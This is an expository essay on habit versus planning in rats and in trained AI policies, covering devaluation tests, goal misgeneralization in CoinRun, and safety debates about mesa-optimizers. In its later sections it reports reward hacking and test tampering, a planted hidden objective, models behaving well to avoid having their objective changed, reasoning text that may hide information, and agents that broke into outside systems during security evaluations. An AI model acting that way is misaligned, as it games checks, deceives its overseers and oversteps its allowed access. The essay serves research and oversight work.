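Moderately trained rats press the lever less after the food's value drops, so they must be using a connection between the lever, this particular food and its new value. Extensively trained rats press as before, so they are acting on something they stored earlier, and psychologists call their pressing habitual.

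Some actions stay flexible despite long practice. Rats that learned two actions for two different foods still responded to devaluation after extensive training. Entry into the food compartment, the last step before the reward, also stayed sensitive to devaluation, although Daw and colleagues consider that evidence less persuasive. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept adjusting even after overtraining, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats inflexible. The two ways of choosing therefore seem to coexist, with practice shifting control from one to the other.

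One can run the same test on a trained network by changing the value of an outcome without retraining, then observing the network's behavior. The network must have some way to detect the change. Horde chess was a rough version of this test, but the network trained on ChessBench had no input that could have indicated the new goal.

### Three designs in a small maze

In an example maze, a left door leads to a room with cup A, and a right door leads to a room with cups B and C. Cup A holds 10 pellets, B holds 4 and C is empty. Three agents learn the maze, and all go left.

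The first agent stores action values, meaning one number for each door. The second uses a successor representation, an idea of Dayan's that stores how often the agent expects to visit each place. It computes the value of a place s as

V(s) = Σ over s′ of M(s,s′) · w(s′),

where M(s,s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting less, and w(s′) is the reward at s′. The third agent is a planner, which stores where each door leads and what each cup holds, and works out the rest when it has to choose.

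The experimenter now makes one change and places the agent next to it, so the agent learns about the change without walking there from the start. The table gives each agent's values for the left and right doors on its next trip, ignoring the discount on later visits. Going right is correct in every case.

| Agent | Cup A emptied | Way to cup A blocked | 20 pellets put in cup C |
|---|---|---|---|
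| Stored action values | 10 and 4, goes left | 10 and 4, goes left | 10 and 4, goes left |
| Successor representation | 0 and 4, goes right | 10 and 4, goes left | 10 and 4, goes left |
| Planner | 0 and 4, goes right | 0 and 4, goes right | 10 and 20, goes right |

The stored action values can't change until a trip from the start turns out badly. The successor representation does better when cup A is empty, because it multiplies the expected visit to the cup by the new reward of zero. When the way to cup A is blocked, it still predicts that visit, because the count stored for the left door hasn't changed.

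The visit counts also fail for cup C, because they reflect the agent's past behavior, and the trained agent always went to B after taking the right door. If the agent had learned its counts while wandering at random, it would expect half a visit to each cup on the right. It would then value the right door at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 and choose correctly.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated agents in larger mazes where the reward moved or a route was blocked. After exploring at random, an agent using the successor representation found the shortest path to a new reward, but it kept heading toward a new barrier. An agent using stored values failed both tests, even with one step of look-ahead. Changing the parameters did not fix any of these failures.

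The successor representation chooses quickly, with one multiplication and sum per option, but it needs an entry for every pair of places, or 10,000 for 100 squares. Russek and colleagues also propose recomputing the visit counts at the moment of choice from the probabilities T of moving from each place to the next:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. This would fix the blocked route in the small maze. It wouldn't fix cup C, because T still describes where the old policy went.

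Researchers run similar tests on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and choose between the two starting points. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had difficulty when the transitions changed, as the successor representation does. A system that passes the devaluation test may therefore not be planning.

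### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels in which the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

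Unlike devaluation, the experiment changes the coin's position but not its value. It tests whether the agent was ever aiming for the coin.

Success rates alone can mislead, because an agent often hits the coin on its way to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59 percent of test levels, against 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

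When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and more randomness increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) replicated the original failure, then found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

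Slightly varying where the reward appears doesn't always stop an agent from relying on its location. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but it often did.

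In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When the ratio was reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A network that copies a search could likewise keep pursuing an intermediate goal after it stops being useful, since it is trained on many more steps toward the objective than arrivals at it.

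Langosco and colleagues also asked when such a failure counts as pursuing a goal. They compared two predictions of an agent's path, one assuming that it seeks some reward and the other that it follows a fixed rule. In a small grid world, they estimated a probability above 99.9 percent that a policy heading for the old goal was goal-directed, and 7 percent for a policy that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point.

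### The policy and its evaluator learned different things

The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated their value. Training adjusted the actor according to which moves turned out better than the critic had estimated. If a policy simply learned its evaluator's objective, the actor and critic should agree.

Langosco and colleagues first checked which states the critic estimated to have high value, using 950 images from different parts of the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went through the wall and continued right all 114 times it got there.

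Training therefore produced a critic that assigned high value to reaching the wall and an actor that moved right, and neither was directed at the coin. So one can't safely infer a policy's objective from the evaluator that trained it. However, the actor learned by trial and error, and a student trained directly on a search's choices might follow the search's evaluator more closely. Langosco and colleagues also say they did not show that their agents perform any internal search. An agent can misgeneralize a goal in their sense while following a rule as simple as "go right and avoid hazards".

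### Copying the evaluator's mistakes

A distilled policy learns from what the search selected, which may differ from what the designer wanted. If a reward model overrates long answers, best-of-n selects long answers and the student learns to write them. The student's training includes no separate record of what the designer wanted, so it can't reveal the error. Correcting the reward model doesn't change the student, which keeps writing long answers until someone retrains it, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

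Filtering the teacher's outputs may not remove an unwanted aim, because a student can pick up tendencies that the selected answers don't display. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers prompted a model to exploit the tests in programming problems, discarded the solutions that did so, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before. According to the researchers, this happened because the remaining solutions still contained more reasoning about cheating than usual.

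### Goals as inputs

A developer can also make the objective an input to the policy. A goal-conditioned policy has the form π(a|s,g), where g is the goal, so changing the objective requires only a new g. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models concerns policies of this kind.

In the small maze, a goal-conditioned policy could store "left" for cup A and "right" for cups B and C. Given C as the goal, it goes right at once. It passes the devaluation test only if something outside the policy determines that C has become the best cup and supplies it as the new goal. A policy that stored only moves would still go left for A even if the way there from the left room closed and a passage from the right room opened.

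The CoinRun result suggests another way this design can fail. If the stated goal in training was always the object at the right-hand end, a network could earn full reward without using the goal. Training makes the network use the goal only if the goal varies independently of the situation.

### Language models with a planted objective

With language models, researchers usually don't know what objective training has instilled, so some have instilled one deliberately. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, taught a model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what it had learned, and three found the objective.

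A policy that had only stored rewarded behavior wouldn't generalize this way. The model's behavior followed its information about what reward models favor, as one would expect if it had learned a general aim of scoring well with them. This shows that a language model can acquire such an aim, but not that ordinary training produces one, since the researchers designed their training to instill it. A further test, devaluation, would be to tell the model that reward models no longer make a certain error and check whether it stops exploiting that error.

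Evidence from ordinary training is more ambiguous. Language models have tampered with the tests that grade their code, and many people take this "reward hacking" as evidence that models pursue reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner argues that the name is misleading, and that the behavior would not seem to refute his earlier post if people called it "specification gaming". A model may edit a test to make the tests pass, without pursuing the reward that followed passing tests in training.

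One reader replied that models do seem to pursue "the task", but that they interpret it as something closer to reward than to what people intended. The reader doubts that o3 would take direct control of its reward if it could. But if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continues, the reader expects training to become unsafe for much the same reasons that a pure reward optimizer would be. On this view, the exact objective matters less than how far it is from the designer's.

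### What decides how much a policy keeps

Daw and colleagues' theory of why rats form habits gives part of the answer for networks. They propose that the brain has a search system and a system of stored values, and that whichever has the more certain estimate controls each action. Search uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about a maze immediately changes every prediction that depends on it, but each step of search adds some error. Recalling a stored value adds almost no error, but stored values take more experience to learn and go out of date when the world changes.

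In their simulations, long training therefore shifted control of the lever press to stored values, while the search system still controlled entry to the food compartment, which takes one less step of search. With two actions and two foods, each stored value was learned from less experience, so the search system stayed in control in that case too. Training a network doesn't weigh uncertainties this way, but it involves a similar tradeoff between the data needed to store answers and the computation needed to work them out.

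A distilled policy is most likely to keep only the search's behavior, and not its objective, when it trains for one objective in a stable environment, has plenty of examples and must answer in a single pass. The chess networks that copy Stockfish's moves are an example. Training only on the moves the search chose also does little to teach the policy why those moves were good.

A student is more likely to retain value estimates when it has to predict scores for many options, including those the search rejected, as the ChessBench action-value network does. These estimates can rank unfamiliar options, but only by the search's original objective. For example, a network that stores a 70 percent chance of checkmate has no separate term for checkmate to replace if the rules change.

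A network is likely to learn an adjustable goal only when the objective changes during training, the network receives information about the change, and there are too many objectives to memorize an answer for each. Training on instructions meets these conditions for goals written in prompts, but not for preferences that the reward model applies to every prompt, such as a preference for long answers. A language model can therefore follow new instructions while keeping habits that no instruction mentions.

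## Whether risk depends on search inside the network

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a policy that stores a search's choices but not its objective is any safer than the search, mainly because they disagree about what the policy will do in situations that training didn't cover.

### Why a learned searcher might be worse

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with mesa-optimizers, trained networks that search for options that score well on an objective of their own. If that objective differs from the training objective, the network can stay competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal its developers never chose. A mesa-optimizer that understands its own training could also behave well to keep developers from changing its objective. A network that only stores good responses has no step in which it could work out this strategy.

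Millidge also argues that a planner with enough computation can find options far from anything it has done before, while an amortized policy can depart from past behavior only as far as its network generalizes. He thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalize arbitrarily far. Extra training only brings the policy closer to the solutions in its data, so it should make the policy safer if unsafe behavior is very unlikely under those data. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, in which the network gives a dangerous action more probability than the data justify.

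Millidge also expects amortized systems to improve along smooth curves with diminishing returns, which makes sudden jumps in ability less likely. In theory, developers could then work out how a system behaves outside its training data before they release it. He says everything about a powerful planner depends on its reward function, whereas the developers of an amortized agent can also choose its training data and might manage to instill a rough version of human values. He thinks advanced AI will probably be a mostly amortized hybrid, but he is very unsure.

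Tests on chess networks partly support him. In unfamiliar starting positions, the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained kept playing its usual pawn moves. But the same action can have different results in a new situation. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin did what had worked in training, and a similar habit in a system that controls money or computers could do damage without any new kind of behavior.

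Predicting such failures is also harder than Millidge suggests. One commenter on his post pointed out that scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data. Misgeneralization should shrink as models and datasets grow, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody can list all the ways real use might differ from training. KataGo, for example, still had its blind spot after it became superhuman.

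Another commenter objected to the idea that modeling a distribution makes a system benign, because "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". A dangerous planner's moves also form a distribution, and a network that fits them closely enough will act like the planner. Focusing on data quality doesn't solve the problem either, because developers have no dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent AI should behave that they could train a system to imitate. Someone else defended Millidge, arguing that his description does rule things out, such as a language model producing a real textbook from 2100. That defense is weaker for a system that generates its own training data.

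Readers also questioned the claim that a forward pass contains no search. One commenter took language models' skill at imitating people who pursue goals as evidence that the models do something close to search internally. Another replied that large-scale training could produce heuristics that look goal-directed without any search.

The evidence is better for a simpler kind of optimization. Language models can solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, and Millidge himself suggests that they may do this by running an iterative method in their layers. According to Johannes von Oswald, who researches learned optimization, training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence can produce algorithms based on gradient descent within its activations. So a fixed-length pass can do some optimization. But fitting a line to a few examples is much easier than comparing plans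 by their effects on the world, and the complexity results that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite suggest that one pass can't do the harder search in general.

### Plans that are dangerous whatever produced them

Other researchers think what happens inside the network is secondary. In a written debate about this in September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI that solves intellectual problems might be less dangerous than one that tries to achieve outcomes in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." If a powerful system's outputs can start a dangerous chain of events, he said, it doesn't matter that its programmers labeled the task intellectual.

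In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, discussed by email how to summarize that debate. Shah proposed that the plan itself is risky, even if no agent wanted the goal it serves. Yudkowsky thought that last phrase was confused. But he agreed that an AI that only states plans is not much safer if people are supposed to save the world by carrying them out, because a plan too weak to do great harm in human hands would also be too weak to do that much good. Similarly, he considers AI that outdoes people at alignment research dangerous because the work is so powerful, whatever method produces it.

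Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, supports this with a thought experiment. Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some feat far beyond human ability, such as running fast simulations of whole human brains. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Plans that succeed at something so hard usually involve acquiring a lot of knowledge and technology, and they are more likely to succeed if they also involve gathering resources and removing threats. People depend on those resources and could themselves be a threat, for instance by building a rival AI.

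In this argument, the danger comes from how hard it is to find a plan that is both powerful and safe. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post about these debates, notes that the same difficulty arises for an AI that acts for itself and for an oracle that only outputs plans. It would arise for an amortized policy too. Following a plan for a lethal virus would be equally deadly whether a single forward pass or a tree search had produced it.

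### Which plans will appear

We can't infer much about how likely a system is to produce a harmful plan from the share of successful plans that are harmful, unless we also know how training weights those plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 plans that would achieve some ambitious goal are harmful. A random draw from these plans is harmful 99.9 percent of the time. But suppose a policy trained on human plans gives each harmless plan 10,000 times the probability of each harmful one. Its successful plans are harmful only about 9 percent of the time, because 999/(999 + 10,000) is about 0.09.

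Bensinger anticipates this, and expects current methods to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of very capable people. He says the same of systems trained to imitate people, if they become able to do such feats, because a system can predict people without being like them, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud. This is a claim about how trained networks generalize, so the argument from plans depends on mechanism.

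*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether a system's motives must resemble ours for the system to generalize well enough. Image classifiers make mistakes people wouldn't, yet they can be reliable enough for real use outside their training data. The essay suggests that AI systems with alien motives might be similar, but it also says that relying on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power is extremely dangerous.

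*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a 2023 post, gives a reason to expect trained systems to behave unlike planners. Evolution and gradient descent have far more time and compute than the systems they produce, and they can select on actual outcomes, which a planner has to predict. The selection process can therefore evaluate long-term consequences much more easily than the system can. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without calculating how the injury would affect their number of descendants. The post concludes that treating intelligent systems as pure explicit optimizers leads to wrong predictions about what they do in new situations.

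One commenter replied that people who worry about explicit optimizers expect a self-improving AI to replace its heuristics with real-time optimization. After some discussion, the commenter agreed that even a powerful AI would use heuristics for most decisions and save explicit thought for new situations. This is little reassurance about the tasks that concern Bensinger, who thinks nearly everything we would want from an AI doing novel science lies outside its training distribution.

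In the 2021 debate, Ngo made the related argument that AI trained mainly to predict the world would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. For example, an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well about the data but lose track of its purpose over a month. Yudkowsky replied that skills are harder to separate than this suggests. A system trained only to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he thought that whatever makes a system very good at science would also carry over to other things.

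Selection during training can also change the weights. Suppose a policy proposes one harmful plan for every 1,000 harmless ones, and harmful plans succeed 20 percent of the time while harmless ones succeed 10 percent of the time. Each round of training the policy to copy its successful plans doubles the ratio of harmful to harmless plans. If the success rates stay the same, ten rounds multiply the ratio by 1,024, and about half of the policy's plans are harmful. This could happen even if every pass through the network were fully amortized. The policy's past behavior is therefore a good guide to its future behavior only if we also know how training selected its plans. An evaluation that scores only success won't show the shift toward harmful plans.

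### Steering without search

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only one kind of optimization, which Demski calls selection. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try out many options and score them, and only its final choice counts. In control, a system follows a single path and has to act well as it goes, because every action counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course, probably by formula, without comparing alternative flight paths. It tracks its target and hits it, but has no objective by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A plant, which is a more complicated example, achieves complex things in a complex environment with no apparent target represented inside it.

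Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because every move in the game counts, but it chooses each move by selection. Most amortized policies are instead controllers that a selection process produced during training. Demski thinks a system becomes agent-like somewhere before the point where it searches. A powerful controller might therefore be badly misaligned without planning to deceive anyone, although Demski adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident.

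Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks, separating mesa-search, in which a network compares options internally, from mesa-control, in which it steers toward a goal without comparing options. Mesa-control seemed less worrying at first because a mesa-controller doesn't plan strategically using a model of the world. But a report described reinforcement learning agents that kept improving at new tasks after their parameters had stopped changing. Faced with slot machines with unknown payouts, the agents tried several and then settled on the best. A system that learns within a task could adapt to new conditions in clever ways, with or without search, so Demski came to expect mismatched objectives more often.

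Several readers thought that the slot-machine result showed very little, because a good policy for unknown slot machines has to respond to what it has observed, just as a network playing Pong has to respond to where the ball is. Demski's example shows how gradually such responses can become learning. A weather predictor does better after seeing one rainy day if rainy days come in runs, but it needs something closer to a general way of learning if the patterns keep changing. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the post that discussed these agents, doubted that the line between mesa-search and mesa-control means much. The commenter considered some internal searches harmless and worried more that limits placed on the training algorithm might not hold for procedures that develop inside the network.

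Demski also remarked that a compact network might store the results of a search and so act like an agent that searches, which would be just as concerning. That is true for the situations the network has stored. In other situations, a stored policy and a planner can act differently, as the devaluation test shows.

Turner also questions the assumption that a capable agent searches for whatever its own evaluator scores highest. Such a search tends to find the evaluator's errors. Turner argues that an agent's values can instead shape which plans it thinks of, so it needn't look for inputs that fool its evaluator. For example, a parent who wants her children to be healthy thinks of meals and doctor's appointments, without searching every possible plan for the one that would best convince her that they are healthy.

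MuZero offers some support, because its search works well only when its policy network proposes the actions. But good proposals only partly protect the evaluator, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Developers also often add a search that the agent wouldn't run by itself, such as best-of-n with hundreds of candidates.

### Long chains of amortized steps

Much of this debate took place before today's reasoning models and agents, which produce long sequences of goal-directed action from many forward passes. An agent can write down several options, explain why one seems best, try it with a tool and revise its plan based on the result. Even if each pass is amortized, the whole process compares options against a goal, which may be an instruction in the prompt. The chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained wrote out and scored a whole search tree in one call. The network together with its text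 meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, even though the network alone might not, so the answer depends largely on whether we count the text as part of the system.

Millidge described written reasoning as a very basic form of planning, and warned that a language model might hide information for its later steps in the text it writes. One commenter expected people to build explicit optimizers around amortized models. Another worried about a hybrid in which a language model proposes a few abstract strategies, a search picks one, and the system repeats the process for tactics and individual actions. Searching over a few sensible strategies takes far less compute than searching over every detailed action, so the usual argument that explicit optimization is impractical in the real world applies much less to such a hybrid.

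An amortized agent is also less likely to stay near past behavior over a long chain of actions. Suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of doing something unlike anything in its training. Over 10 steps, the chance of at least one such action is about 1 percent. Over 1,000 steps, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After the first such action, the agent is in a less familiar situation. The calculation assumes the steps are independent and ignores the agent's ability to notice and undo its mistakes.

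In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 was unlike the systems that would prove most dangerous, partly because nobody could run it with a deeper search, as one can with MuZero. Developers can now similarly give reasoning models more tokens or more attempts, although the gains eventually level off. Ngo's 2021 example of an AI that loses track of long tasks described a real weakness, but it depended on nobody training the AI to keep track, and developers now train for long tasks.

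In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their own agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security evaluations. These incidents show that systems built from chains of forward passes can do serious harm, so making each pass purely amortized doesn't guarantee safety. They don't show how the agents chose their actions. The networks may have compared plans before writing anything, or reinforcement learning may have made persistence a habit. The agents' written reasoning is some evidence, but it can leave out the computation that determined the choice. We also don't know whether the agents would have stopped if breaking in had no longer helped with the task.

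### What each view would have developers check

If a learned searcher is the main danger, developers should look inside the network for an objective and test what they find by editing it, as Bush and colleagues did with the plans in a Sokoban network. If the network ran one general search with a replaceable goal, developers could in principle put in a different goal. Skeptics doubt that real systems will be organized so neatly. Less complete tools could still help, for example by revealing that a model is representing how to make a pathogen while it answers an unrelated question. For agents, developers also have to inspect the text passed from one step to the next, which may carry information a reader wouldn't notice.

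If control matters as much as search, internal structure is a less useful guide to risk, and developers should test how behavior changes with conditions, as the devaluation test does. A commenter on Millidge's post proposed a related test comparing a policy trained on a reward model with one that uses the reward model to choose among samples, in situations also new to the reward model. Such tests apply equally to controllers and searchers, but they cover only the conditions someone thinks to try, and a system that recognizes a test may behave differently in use.

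If the danger is in the plan, developers should check outputs before anyone acts on them. Shah thinks a harmful plan would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads, so relying on people to carry out plans could prevent disaster up to some level of AI ability, perhaps a high enough one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no person could check. A more ordinary case is an agent that works through tools. Its plan may consist of thousands of small actions that each look harmless, so a reviewer who approves them one at a time can miss their combined effect.
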